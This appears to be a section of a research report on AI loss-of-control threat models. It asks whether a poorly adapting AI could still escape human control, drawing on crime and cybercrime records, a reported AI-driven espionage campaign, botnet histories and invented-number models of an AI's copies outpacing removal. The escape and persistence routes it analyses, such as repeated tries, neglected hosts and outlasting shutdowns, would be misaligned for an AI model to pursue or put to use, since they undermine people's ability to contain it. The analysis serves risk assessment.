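Passive loss of control requires even less from the AI system, because the people who hand over decisions also remove the obstacles. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) make a similar point about a wider group of risks, including growing dependence on AI and the concentration of power. These risks arise from how society uses AI, and no individual system has to behave badly.

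In a passive scenario, people or organisations take almost every step. For example, a bank lets a system approve small loans, then large ones. Its competitors do the same. The staff who used to check the decisions move to other jobs, and new staff never learn to check them.

Some of the human steps have already appeared on a small scale. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. The same report cites a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. These are examples of people checking less and losing some of the skill they would need to take over again, though neither is a loss of control and the second comes from one clinical setting.

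Poor adaptability might slow this process, because a system that fails whenever something unexpected happens is a bad choice for making important decisions. But if surprises are rare, or junior staff quietly deal with them, managers may hand over many decisions before they notice the weakness. Uuk and colleagues excluded passive routes from their review, so its ratings don't cover them.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

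On the active routes, an agent that can't work out a solution may still find one by trying repeatedly. The following simple example uses invented numbers to show how much difference this can make.

Suppose a route contains five obstacles, and an agent that adapts badly has probability p = 0.05 of passing each one on each try. If it gets only one try at each obstacle, its chance of passing all five is p^5, or about 3 in 10 million, which on its own makes the route seem impassable.

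Now suppose that failures cost nothing and that nobody notices them, so the agent can make up to n = 60 tries at each obstacle. Its chance of passing one obstacle is

1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.954,

and its chance of passing all five is 0.954^5, or about 0.79. The agent has become no better at solving problems. It needs about 20 tries per obstacle on average, and it usually has enough.

In the third case, the number of tries is unlimited, but each failure has a probability d = 0.1 of ending the whole attempt, perhaps because someone sees it and shuts the agent down. Let q be the chance of eventually passing one obstacle. Either the agent passes at once, or it fails, survives the failure and is back where it started:

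q = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)q.

Solving for q gives

q = p / (p + (1 − p)d) = 0.05 / 0.145 ≈ 0.345.

The agent's chance of passing all five obstacles is q^5, or about 0.5%. The one-in-ten risk per failure has lowered that chance from 79%, even though the agent can keep trying for as long as it survives.

The second column of results shows the same calculation for a more adaptable agent, which is assumed to pass each obstacle half the time.

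| Conditions (invented) | Chance of passing all five if p = 0.05 | Chance of passing all five if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One try at each obstacle | 0.0000003 | 0.03 |
| Up to sixty free, unnoticed tries at each | 0.79 | Almost 1 |
| Unlimited tries, each failure ends the attempt with probability 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.62 |

The adaptable agent has only a small advantage when failure has no consequences, because the other agent can succeed by persisting. When failure is risky, the adaptable agent is more than 100 times as likely to succeed. Learning that a system adapts badly should therefore reassure an assessor more about routes where failure is risky than about those where it has no consequences.

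These formulas assume that the tries at an obstacle are independent, that each has the same chance of success, and that passing one obstacle doesn't change the chance of passing the next. Real agents can violate any of these assumptions. An agent that enters the same wrong password sixty times has in effect made one try. An average success rate of 5% could mean that the agent has a working method for one obstacle in 20 and no useful idea about the others. If so, sixty tries are no better than one, and the chance of passing all five obstacles goes back to 3 in 10 million.

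In an intermediate case, the agent has a 10% chance per try at half of all obstacles and no chance at the other half. Its average success rate on a single try is still 5%. With sixty tries and no penalty for failing, it will almost always pass an obstacle of the first kind, but the chance that five obstacles in a row are all of that kind is only about 3%. An assessor therefore needs to know more than the average. Running each task many times and recording which ones the agent never passes would help separate obstacles that take persistence from those for which the agent's known methods don't work at all.

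Dependence between obstacles can also raise the risk. If the same skill gets an agent past several of them, an agent that passes the first is more likely to pass the rest, so multiplying the average chances for each obstacle underestimates the chance of getting past them all.

An agent can therefore substitute repeated attempts for insight only where failure does little to set it back and a method it already knows might work. Variable steps often meet the first condition. An agent installing software on an unmonitored computer can read an error message, change a setting and try again for little more than the cost of running the model. Opposed steps meet it less often, since a company may close an account after a few failed identity checks.

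Removing obstacles also helps an agent with little insight. In the example with risky failures, reducing the number of obstacles from five to three raises the chance of success from about 0.005 to 0.04. An operator can accidentally remove such obstacles by giving an agent a funded account and permission to start new servers.

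## How much harm human offenders do with routine methods

The success rates in the last example were invented, but there are real records of how human offenders handle similar problems, such as getting in somewhere, obtaining money, and evading the people looking for them. Many rely on routine tradecraft, meaning known methods that they repeat from one offence to the next. If people have done enormous harm this way, it is harder to claim that an AI system would need new ideas to do the same. These records are good evidence that harm doesn't require new methods, but weaker evidence about systems that can't improvise, because nearly all the offenders could improvise.

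### Crimes as scripts

People who eat in restaurants follow a stored sequence of steps instead of working out what to do each time. They enter, wait for a table, order, eat, pay and leave. Cognitive scientists call such a sequence a script. Cornish (1994), in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*, applied the idea to crime so that people who know all the stages of an offence can look for the best place to interrupt it.

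In Cornish's general sequence, the offender first prepares, often away from the scene. The offender then enters the setting, waits for the right conditions or creates them, takes the steps that lead up to the offence, commits it, and deals with the aftermath. The table applies this sequence to joyriders who steal a car from a car park. It draws partly on Cornish's example, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reproduces with matching preventive measures. The last column adds the marks from the previous section.

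| Stage | What the offender does | What can get in the way | Likely mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Gets equipment and perhaps a partner | The partner doesn't turn up | Routine |
| Entry and waiting | Goes into the car park and waits for a quiet moment | Measures that deter loiterers | Opposed |
| Selecting a target | Rejects cars with alarms and picks another | Visible protection on the tempting cars | Variable |
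| Completing the theft | Gets in and starts the car | An alarm, an immobiliser or a camera | Opposed |
| Leaving | Drives out | An attendant or an exit barrier | Opposed |
| Aftermath | Drives for fun, then abandons the car | A tracking device, or police watching the usual dumping sites | Opposed |

The offence is common even though there are countermeasures at most of these stages. One reason is that an alarm protects only the car it is fitted to, so a thief who sees one can target another car nearby instead of defeating the alarm.

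Practice also helps offenders get past obstacles they did not plan for that day. In the theory that Cornish draws on, a learner starts with many small pieces of knowledge, and steps that regularly occur together merge into larger units that need little thought. Offenders build their skills mainly by dealing with obstacles, because they work in places where other people want them to fail. Experienced offenders therefore have alternatives ready for many foreseeable setbacks, even ones that were not in the day's plan.

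Offenders can also recombine the methods they know. Cornish divides professional car theft for resale into five parts: theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. If there are two ways of doing each part, there are 2^5 = 32 possible routes. Some combinations don't work, and offenders settle on a few that do. But when the police block a favourite route, an offender may be able to switch to another without inventing a new method. An AI agent that had learned the same ten methods would have the same 32 routes, provided it could tell which were still open.

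### Attackers who put off new work

Computer security offers better numbers. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) assumes that mass attackers, who go after large numbers of ordinary computers, avoid the work of adopting a new exploit (a working way to take advantage of a flaw in a program) as long as the old one is still profitable. Much security advice assumes instead that an attacker who can exploit a flaw will eventually do so.

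Suppose there are N computers, and a share θ of them have a flaw that the attacker can already exploit. Owners install the software maker's repair, called a patch, at a rate λ. The number still open to attack at time t is

N(t) = Nθe^(−λt).

Allodi and colleagues cite a study in which it could take more than six months for 90% of affected owners to install a patch for a security flaw. If 90% have installed it after six months, half the computers are still vulnerable after 55 days and 1% after a year. If a million computers had the flaw at first, that 1% is 10,000 machines, so an old exploit can remain useful long after the patch comes out.

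A new exploit has an up-front cost C. Let rN be the most that it could earn, δ the rate at which the attacker discounts later income, and θ′ the share of computers open to the old and new exploits together. In the model, the attacker puts off the new exploit when

C / (rN) > [δ / (λ + δ)] × (θ′ − θ).

The last bracket is the share of additional computers that the new exploit would reach. An exploit for a second flaw in the same version of a program reaches no additional computers, because every computer with that version already has the first flaw. The right-hand side is then zero, so any cost exceeds it. The model therefore predicts that mass attackers will exploit one flaw per version and largely ignore the others.

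To test this, Allodi and colleagues used attack records from the security company Symantec, covering more than a million computers for up to three years. They paired attacks on similar computers and found that the second attack usually used the same flaw as the first, for all four types of software they examined. Half the computers faced a new flaw only when the attacks were about 800 days apart. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, had earlier found that an exploit lasted about two years before another replaced it.

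The more specific prediction, that attacks on a second flaw in the same version would be the rarest kind, had weaker support. It held for browser plug-ins, but for server software the difference was too small to be sure of, and for Internet Explorer it failed. The researchers traced that failure to a single pair of flaws. The second exploit was essentially the first one rearranged, with different variable names, so it took almost no work to make. That explanation fits the model, though the researchers found it only after seeing the result.

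These records are old (collected in July 2013) and cover one company's customers. The team also could not tell which attacks came from the same person. Allodi and colleagues say the pattern could also arise because only a handful of people have the skill to write working exploits, but they think the busy underground market for exploits makes this unlikely.

The difference between these explanations matters a lot for judging the inability argument. A work-averse attacker can do something new but waits until it is profitable. An attacker who could never do anything new would have its income follow the declining curve above and eventually run out. Yet many mass attackers may be unable to do anything new and still make money, because they seldom develop exploits themselves and instead take them from a shared pool, often by buying or renting them. One person's new idea can therefore keep many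 imitators in business, and an AI system with money and access to the same market might not need new ideas of its own either.

### How break-ins start

More recent figures come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches from roughly the year to autumn 2025. Where the entry point was known, attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of breaches and through abused credentials, such as stolen passwords, in 13%. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), credentials lost the top position for the first time in the Verizon report's 19 years.

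Google's security company Mandiant found similar results in its own investigations of attacks in 2025. Its *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) ranks exploits first at 32%, followed by voice phishing (deceiving someone by phone) at 11%. Stolen credentials accounted for 9%, according to SecurityWeek.

Neither percentage separates publicly known flaws from flaws that attackers had just discovered, but many of the exploited flaws were probably old. The United States government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to use, and organisations had fully fixed only 26% of those that affected them, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Help Net Security attributes the rise in exploitation to slow patching, since Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws.

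Mandiant also has evidence pointing the other way. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates that attackers first exploited flaws a mean of seven days before a patch was released. A few flaws that attackers used months early could produce this mean, so it doesn't show when exploitation typically began. But some attackers clearly do find and use new flaws, and Kutscher links the early exploitation to espionage groups that want to stay hidden for a long time. He still attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to "fundamental human and systemic failures".

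Many offenders also carry out only some of the steps in a crime. In ransomware attacks, where criminals lock a victim's files or threaten to publish them and demand payment, 30% of Mandiant's cases began with access that someone else had already obtained. One group breaks into many organisations by simple means and passes the access to another group that specialises in extortion. A group that could not complete the whole offence can therefore still carry out the break-in. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, partly because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in.

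### Manuals and dull work

In August 2021 a disgruntled associate of the ransomware group Conti published its training manuals, which explained in Russian, step by step, how to work through a victim's network with widely available tools. In February 2022, after the group declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, someone published a large collection of its internal chats. Researchers who read them found that the group had salaries, managers and a recruitment department.

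The ransomware group Conti did great damage with routine methods. The FBI estimated that by January 2022 Conti had more than 1,000 victims, who had paid more than $150 million. Its attack on Ireland's health service in May 2021 forced hospitals to cancel appointments and go back to paper records. Few of the people involved had to invent anything, because the group had written down what worked.

A manual is weaker evidence about what happens when its instructions fail. The leaked chats include staff asking colleagues for help with things that weren't working, and a manual leaves those conversations out. The people following the manual also used ordinary human understanding to fill its gaps. An AI agent given the same manual might not be able to fill them as well.

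*Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier, Clayton, Hutchings and Thomas, 2020) uses interviews and posts from forums and chat channels to describe the work of cybercriminals, particularly those who run services for other offenders, such as paid attacks that knock websites offline. Much of the work is maintenance and customer support. Servers go down, customers complain, or a supplier closes an account, and the person running the service has to fix the problem each time. Some find the work so boring that they quit.

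This evidence counts against the view that serious cybercrime depends on brilliance. It counts less clearly against the inability argument, because work that bores a person can still be hard for an agent. Each small failure may be easy to fix, but there are many of them. Suppose a service has ten small failures a day and the agent running it can fix 99% of them. If every unfixed failure shuts the service down for good, the chance that it lasts 30 days is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the agent can fix 99.9%, the chance is about 74%. Real failures are often less final, but an agent can be good at fixing routine problems and still be unable to run a service unattended for long. The models that the UK AI Security Institute tested on replication tasks had the most trouble with this kind of upkeep.

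### An AI espionage campaign with ordinary tools

In November 2025 Anthropic described a campaign in which human spies had an AI agent do most of the hacking. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. The operators gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, open-source tools that security testers use every day, and built a harness that let the agent move from one stage of an attack to the next.

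Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, compared this group, GTG-1002, with others that had misused Anthropic's models. They examined 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched what each account had done to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, while the median account used 16. Dozens of accounts with only medium risk scores had a record comparable to GTG-1002's, and several low-risk ones used more than 30 techniques. Yet GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, and it had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Guru and colleagues think the difference lay in how the group linked familiar techniques and let the agent decide what to do next.

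In Anthropic's original account, human operators still chose the targets and approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to get further into the network, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against a small number. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so someone had to check its results.

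The campaign is strong evidence that an attacker can do serious damage without new techniques. It is not evidence that an attacker can do so without adapting, because the agent chose its next step based on what it found. The public account also does not make clear how often the agent got stuck and a person helped it. An assessor would need to know this before concluding that the agent handled obstacles alone.

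Most people behind the other accounts used the models to prepare. Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) used them to move between computers inside a victim's network, the stage at which an attacker has to respond to unfamiliar surroundings. That may be changing, because the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection could explain part of the rise. Anthropic also devised the risk score itself, and the score is based partly on how much the model contributed, so it partly measures how heavily people relied on AI.

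Verizon also found that AI-assisted malware mostly used familiar techniques. Fewer than 2.5% of its observations of such malware involved techniques with at most one known example. Some of the AI results in Verizon's report come from Anthropic's data, so the two reports shouldn't count as independent evidence. Verizon's analysts concluded that AI was mainly speeding up techniques that defenders could already detect, but said this conclusion might already be out of date, according to Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*.

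### Terrorists who copy and terrorists who invent

Nearly all the evidence so far has come from computer crime, so violent offenders are a useful check. Bruce Hoffman, a historian of terrorism, has long argued that terrorists are politically radical but conservative in their methods. They mostly stay with guns and bombs because these are familiar and likely to work. Adam Dolnik reached a similar view in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (2007), which compared groups that innovated with groups that hardly did. He found that most changes were small improvements to existing methods, often made in response to new security measures.

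Human offenders have killed many people with routine methods. The bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 was a type terrorists had used many times before. The Greek group 17 November killed 23 people between 1975 and 2002 with a small set of methods that changed slowly. The police arrested no members for 27 years, and made their breakthrough only when a bomb went off early in the hands of the man carrying it.

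Attackers who tried new methods have often achieved less than they hoped. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attacks with biological weapons caused no known deaths. Its 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo underground injured many people and killed more than a dozen, far fewer than the sect had hoped to kill and fewer than some attackers have killed with ordinary explosives. Earlier that year, a plot to destroy about a dozen airliners with a new kind of bomb collapsed after a fire in the plotters' Manila flat brought the police.

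The attacks of 11 September 2001 are the main exception. Hijackings and suicide attacks were both familiar, but the attackers combined them in a way that airlines and passengers were not prepared for, and killed nearly 3,000 people. A defender of the inability argument can fairly point out that the deadliest terrorist attack on record owed much to novelty. The other side can reply that this novelty required only recombining known methods, as in Cornish's car thefts.

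We can't calculate a success rate from these cases because nobody has a complete list of abandoned and failed plots. Plots with ordinary weapons fail too, and historians probably pay more attention to plots that use novel methods, whether or not they succeed. The cases show that mass killing doesn't require a new method, but they don't show how much a new method improves the odds of success.

### What the records leave out

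Even the most repetitive offender can learn almost anything other people can, so it is hard to say what the routine achieved by itself. Cornish thought it likely that many drivers who leave petrol stations without paying are in stolen cars and need fuel, although he admitted that the evidence was sparse. Running out of fuel is an unanticipated obstacle, and the driver deals with it in seconds. The police would record a car theft and perhaps a second theft, listed as unrelated, but nobody would record that the offender had adapted.

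Classification systems hide even more adaptation. Guru and colleagues logged 13,873 actions by banned accounts, and every one fitted a category in the standard catalogue. But the catalogue has no category for an attacker's decision to change course in the middle of an operation, so an attacker who improvised throughout would be recorded the same way as one who followed instructions. Symantec's records have a similar gap, because they show which flaw an attacker tried to exploit but not how the attacker dealt with what happened next. A finding that offenders reuse methods is therefore compatible with a great deal of small-scale adaptation.

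Self-spreading computer programs come closer to a clean test because they cannot improvise. WannaCry, released in May 2017, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days and disrupted hospitals in Britain. It used a flaw for which a patch had been available for two months, and it could do only what its programmers had written into it. So a system with no fluid intelligence can cause serious harm on a large scale. However, the exploit had taken human ingenuity to develop, and the outbreak slowed sharply when a researcher found a way to trigger an off switch in the program, to which WannaCry could not respond.

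Routine methods also work less well over a long career than the human record suggests. Many crimes go unsolved, but repeat offenders risk arrest each time. If every offence carries an independent 5% chance of arrest, the chance of at least one arrest in 50 offences is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Some offenders avoid arrest by living in countries that won't hand them over, as many ransomware criminals do, and others change their methods when the police learn to counter the old ones. But most persistent offenders are caught eventually, and an AI system that had to stay free indefinitely would need to evade capture better than they do.

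Shutting down an AI system differs from arresting a person because operators who shut down one copy may leave others running. But an AI system may meet obstacles at steps that are routine for a person, such as renting a room, showing a passport or asking a cousin for money.

### Harm and lasting power

People using routine methods have caused harm well beyond what Stix and colleagues call deviation on their scale for AI. A ransomware attack that disrupts a country's hospitals for months resembles a bounded loss of control, in which people recover slowly and at great cost. The argument from poor adaptability therefore can't assume that serious harm always requires new methods.

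Some longer-lasting harms require the offender to remain in place, and routine methods can work for this too. The median intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025 went unnoticed for 14 days, which is long enough for extortion. For espionage, the median was 122 days. In cases involving one hidden access program, which attackers install on network equipment that security software can't monitor, the average was 393 days. These intruders often used legitimate credentials and built-in tools, so their activity looked like normal administration. However, they were also skilled people who could intervene when something went wrong. Mandiant's figures also exclude intruders who haven't been found.

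Long survival doesn't necessarily bring much power. Security researchers were still finding Conficker, a self-spreading program from 2008, on neglected computers a decade later. For years no one effectively controlled it, but it changed hardly anyone's life. The militant group 17 November lasted nearly three decades without coming close to governing Greece. The ransomware group Conti broke up in 2022, although many of its members carried on in other groups.

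Organised crime comes closer to lasting power. The Sicilian Mafia has extorted money from businesses for more than a century, largely by repeating threats that people have learned to take seriously. Yet it has never been beyond the reach of the Italian state, which has imprisoned many of its leaders, and it depends on local people who pay, keep silent or help.

Military coups come closest to giving people lasting, uncontrolled power through routine methods. Soldiers have repeatedly taken over governments by following the pattern of earlier coups, and some of the resulting regimes lasted for decades. The officers didn't need a new method because they already commanded armed men, and enough of those men obeyed. An AI system that already controlled forces or infrastructure a country depended on might likewise need very little novelty to seize power. An AI system that started on a rented server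 would first have to gain that control, and there is no recorded case of anyone getting from a comparable starting point to lasting, uncontrolled power by routine methods alone.

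## What changes when people respond and defences move

Routine methods seldom bring lasting power, partly because other people respond to them. The best version of the inability argument relies on this point. An agent can practise for a standard identity check because the check stays the same however many agents attempt it. Similarly, players who found a way to beat OpenAI's Dota 2 program could use it again, because the program didn't learn from its defeats. But people who are trying to stop an agent choose their next measure based on what the agent last did. The better a method has worked, the more likely they are to block it, so practised skill loses value as the agent uses it.

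Most tests of agents don't include people who respond by changing their defences. For example, some cyber ranges (simulated networks for agents to attack) have no active defenders. An agent's success in such a test is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do against people who adapt.

But this version of the argument depends on people noticing the agent, working out what it is, having some means of stopping it, and acting in time. Their response also has to be something the agent can't handle through practice, yet much of what defenders do is routine too. They install patches, close accounts and wipe computers in much the same way each time.

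### Offenders who meet new defences

When a new measure blocks offenders' usual crime, they may switch to another place, time, target or method, which criminologists call displacement. Sometimes crime also falls in nearby places that the measure doesn't cover, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as better locks or lighting to make a particular offence harder or riskier. The evaluations contained 574 observations that could have revealed displacement, where crime shifts to other places or targets, or diffusion, where crime also falls beyond the places or targets the measure covers. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%. When crime was displaced, the amount was on average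 smaller than the reduction the measure achieved.

These percentages are rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, two reviewers independently recorded whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which is weaker than showing that either took place. Many of the 574 observations also come from the same evaluations, so they aren't independent. An evaluation limited to neighbouring streets will also miss an offender who has moved to another city or switched to fraud.

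The result is similar when the new obstacle is police officers instead of a lock. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, reviewed operations that concentrated police effort on small areas. They concluded that displacement is "far from inevitable" and that diffusion appears more likely.

The displacement studies are better evidence that defences work than that inability keeps people safe. Defenders of the inability argument could say that if people with ordinary intelligence often fail to get round a new defence, a system that adapts badly should do worse. But these offenders could have adapted, and many of them probably decided that it wasn't worth the trouble. A teenager who finds the car park guarded can go home, whereas an agent whose goal requires it to keep running has no equivalent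 choice, and its lack of insight wouldn't make it stop trying.

They also cover fairly short periods and mostly ordinary offenders. In *Gearing Up Against Crime*, Ekblom (1997) took a longer view and described crime prevention as an arms race, like that between predators and prey. Safe-makers and safe-breakers are the usual example. Each improvement in safes held for some years, until a few criminals found a way to defeat it, others copied them, and the makers had to improve the safe again. Ekblom concluded that a measure that works today may not work later, so crime preventers have to keep inventing and should try to anticipate how offenders will respond.

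The arms race and the displacement figures are compatible, because most offenders can give up or move on while a small minority looks for a new method that the rest can imitate. For AI systems, the average agent's adaptability may therefore matter less than that of the best agent (or person) whose discoveries the others can copy. The outcome also depends on which side changes faster, so defenders who don't change at all can lose to an opponent that hardly changes.

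### Emotet and Conficker

Two botnets, networks of infected computers controlled remotely, show both possibilities. Criminals used Emotet to get into computers through malicious email attachments and sold access to others. In January 2021 police and prosecutors from eight countries took over the servers that controlled it, and that April they used those servers to remove the program from infected machines, which the program had no means of preventing. But in November 2021 researchers saw a new version spreading, at first through computers that another botnet had already infected, and in early 2022 it was again sending large amounts of malicious email.

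People rebuilt Emotet after the takedown. The program could not have recovered by itself, and the inability argument predicts the same for an AI system that adapts badly and has no human helpers. But the operators seem to have shown more persistence than originality. They had customers, contacts and experience of running a botnet, and the new botnet worked much like the old one. Whether an AI agent could do the same depends partly on its fluid intelligence, and partly on whether it would still have money, contacts and somewhere to run after losing its servers.

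Conficker had no such help for most of its existence. It appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had issued a patch for the month before. Its unknown authors released several new versions over the next few months, while a group of companies and researchers worked to cut them off from it. The group succeeded and the authors gave up, after which nobody directed or changed the program.

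Six years later, nearly a million computers were still infected with the Conficker worm. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) compared how quickly the number fell in different countries and found that national campaigns to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. Infections disappeared even more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP, the old operating system on many of the infected machines. The worm could not adapt, but it outlasted an organised effort to remove it because that effort didn't reach the owners of the remaining machines.

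But Conficker's survival depended on its being harmless. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers saw too little threat in an abandoned botnet to bother with it. An AI system that did serious damage would attract far more effort to remove it. It would also be much harder to overlook, because a large model can't run on the kind of neglected office computer that can host a small worm for years. An agent that spreads as text files could use such a computer, but only while a company kept running the model for it.

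### A race between growth and removal

A simple model with invented numbers shows when a system needs to adapt and how long it has. Let g be the daily rate at which copies of a system make new copies, and r the daily rate at which people remove them. If both rates stay constant, N₀ copies become

N(t) = N₀e^((g − r)t)

after t days. Suppose the number of copies would double every ten days if nobody interfered. Then g = ln 2 / 10 ≈ 0.0693, or about 6.9% a day.

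If people remove 5% of the copies a day, the number still grows by about 1.9% a day and doubles every 36 days. The system can go on using the same methods indefinitely, and its inability to find others costs it nothing. If people remove 12% a day, the number shrinks by about 5.1% a day, and 1,000 copies fall to one after

ln(1,000) / (0.12 − 0.0693) ≈ 136 days.

The system now has to change something before the copies run out. Starting with a million copies instead of 1,000 would only double the time available, to about 273 days.

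The useful time is shorter than that, because most of the copies disappear early. Adding up the days that all the copies spend running during the decline gives 1,000 / 0.0507, or about 19,700 copy-days, and half of these fall within the first 14 days. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of finding a method that makes the numbers grow again. The chance that at least one copy finds it in time is

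1 − e^(−19,700 / 10,000) ≈ 0.86.

The table repeats the calculation for faster removal. The last column is for the case where people respond five times, each time when the system has recovered to 1,000 copies, and the system has to find a new method every time.

| Removal per day (invented) | What happens to 1,000 copies | Chance of finding one new method in time | Chance of doing so five times in a row |
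|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Doubles every 36 days | None needed | None needed |
| 12% | One left after 136 days | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 20% | One left after 53 days | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| 50% | One left after 16 days | 0.21 | 0.0004 |

The last column illustrates the strong form of the argument. With enough copies, a system can get past one new defence by luck, but luck is a poor substitute for adaptability when people respond quickly and keep changing their response. This result depends on people doing both. At 12% a day, the system has almost an even chance of surviving five different responses, although each copy is very bad at finding new methods.

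Several of the assumptions favour the system. Because copies of the same model share blind spots, the true chance could be close to zero. Growth would also slow once the copies had used up the places where they could easily run.

The assumption of a single removal rate has the opposite effect. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 copies are on computers that someone looks after, where people remove 12% a day, and the other ten are on neglected computers, where people remove 1% a day. If each group spreads only among computers of its own kind, the total falls to about 240 by day 40, and the response looks like a success. But by then the ten copies on neglected computers have grown to more than 100. They keep doubling every 12 days or so, and the total is above 1,000 again before day 80. This happens without any copy adapting, because the defenders removed copies quickly only from the computers that someone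 looks after.

Delay also matters, because the number of copies doubles every ten days until people start removing them. If people remove 12% of copies a day, each doubling adds about 14 days to the clean-up. So whether a poorly adapting system would lose this race depends heavily on how fast people can recognise it and agree on what to do.

### How ready people are to respond

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that the research organisation RAND ran to find out how American officials might handle this. Participants played the president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack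 and were spreading around the world.

Participants struggled most with attribution. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, but if a rogue AI system was responsible, they would need to cooperate quickly with China to secure networks, and they couldn't do both. They found some measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they thought the government was poor at shutting down selected systems without shutting down everything, and that it had no plan ready.

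The exercises' findings are opinions about an imagined event, and 33 of the 50 participants were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Because the scenario assumed that the agents had already spread very widely, the exercises can't show how likely such a spread is. They are better evidence about delay, because the participants' uncertainty over whom to blame didn't depend on the agents being clever.

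Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found similar gaps in another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. Governments and companies had no common way of analysing the risk and no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. In the race model, this is the case where removal starts late and stays slow.

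Some governments include AI in their emergency planning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, though this doesn't show that anyone can respond to them quickly.

If an AI system had already spread across the world, the remaining options for countering it would be bad. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. One is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them, and ordinary buildings would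 shield much of the equipment inside. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

Another option is to shut down the internet. Vermeer thinks this would slow a rogue system's spread and coordination but would also disrupt essential services. He thinks the shutdown probably wouldn't be complete, because the internet has many alternative routes. The third option is to release specialised AI programs that hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. These don't exist yet, and people might lose control of them too. Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable.

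This finding has limited bearing on the inability argument, since its defenders deny that a poorly adapting system would ever reach that stage. Vermeer deliberately left out the local measures that would matter while a system was still small, such as cutting the power to a data centre. But he shows that people can't count on a strong response at every stage. A system that became widespread during a long delay might then need little adaptability, because the measures that could still remove it would be so damaging that governments might hesitate to use them.

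*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidental loss of control, in which AI systems interact too fast or become too deeply embedded for people to intervene, from adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidents. These are automatic measures set up in advance, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. He recommends responding to adversarial systems with increasingly severe steps, which people authorise one at a time and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He also sorts incidents into three classes by severity. Class 0 incidents require disrupting no more than a single data centre, Class 1 incidents require restrictions on infrastructure such as networks and computing clusters, and Class 2 incidents require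 widespread emergency shutdowns, including of power.

Gruetzemacher matches slow, deliberate measures to adversaries because he expects adversaries to adapt. A system that worked against people but couldn't adapt wouldn't fit neatly into either of his categories. Circuit-breakers might be enough to stop it, and they would act much sooner. An assessor who was sure the system couldn't adapt could therefore choose a faster and cheaper response, which is a more modest use of that weakness than treating it as proof of safety.

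However, an adversary that adapts poorly can still be hard to remove. One of Gruetzemacher's scenarios involves a swarm of agents, each modestly to moderately capable, that copy themselves across cloud services and consumer devices. He expects them to be hard to eradicate because there are so many of them in so many places, though he also thinks the swarm as a whole could adapt to some extent.

He also distinguishes containing a system from neutralising it. Containment stops the damage, for example by disconnecting the networks a system uses, but copies may survive and spread again if people lift the restrictions too soon. In the race model, a single surviving copy that nobody removes becomes 1,000 copies again in about 100 days, using the same methods as the first time. So if a response is expensive enough that people are eager to end it, a system may be able to outlast it without adapting.

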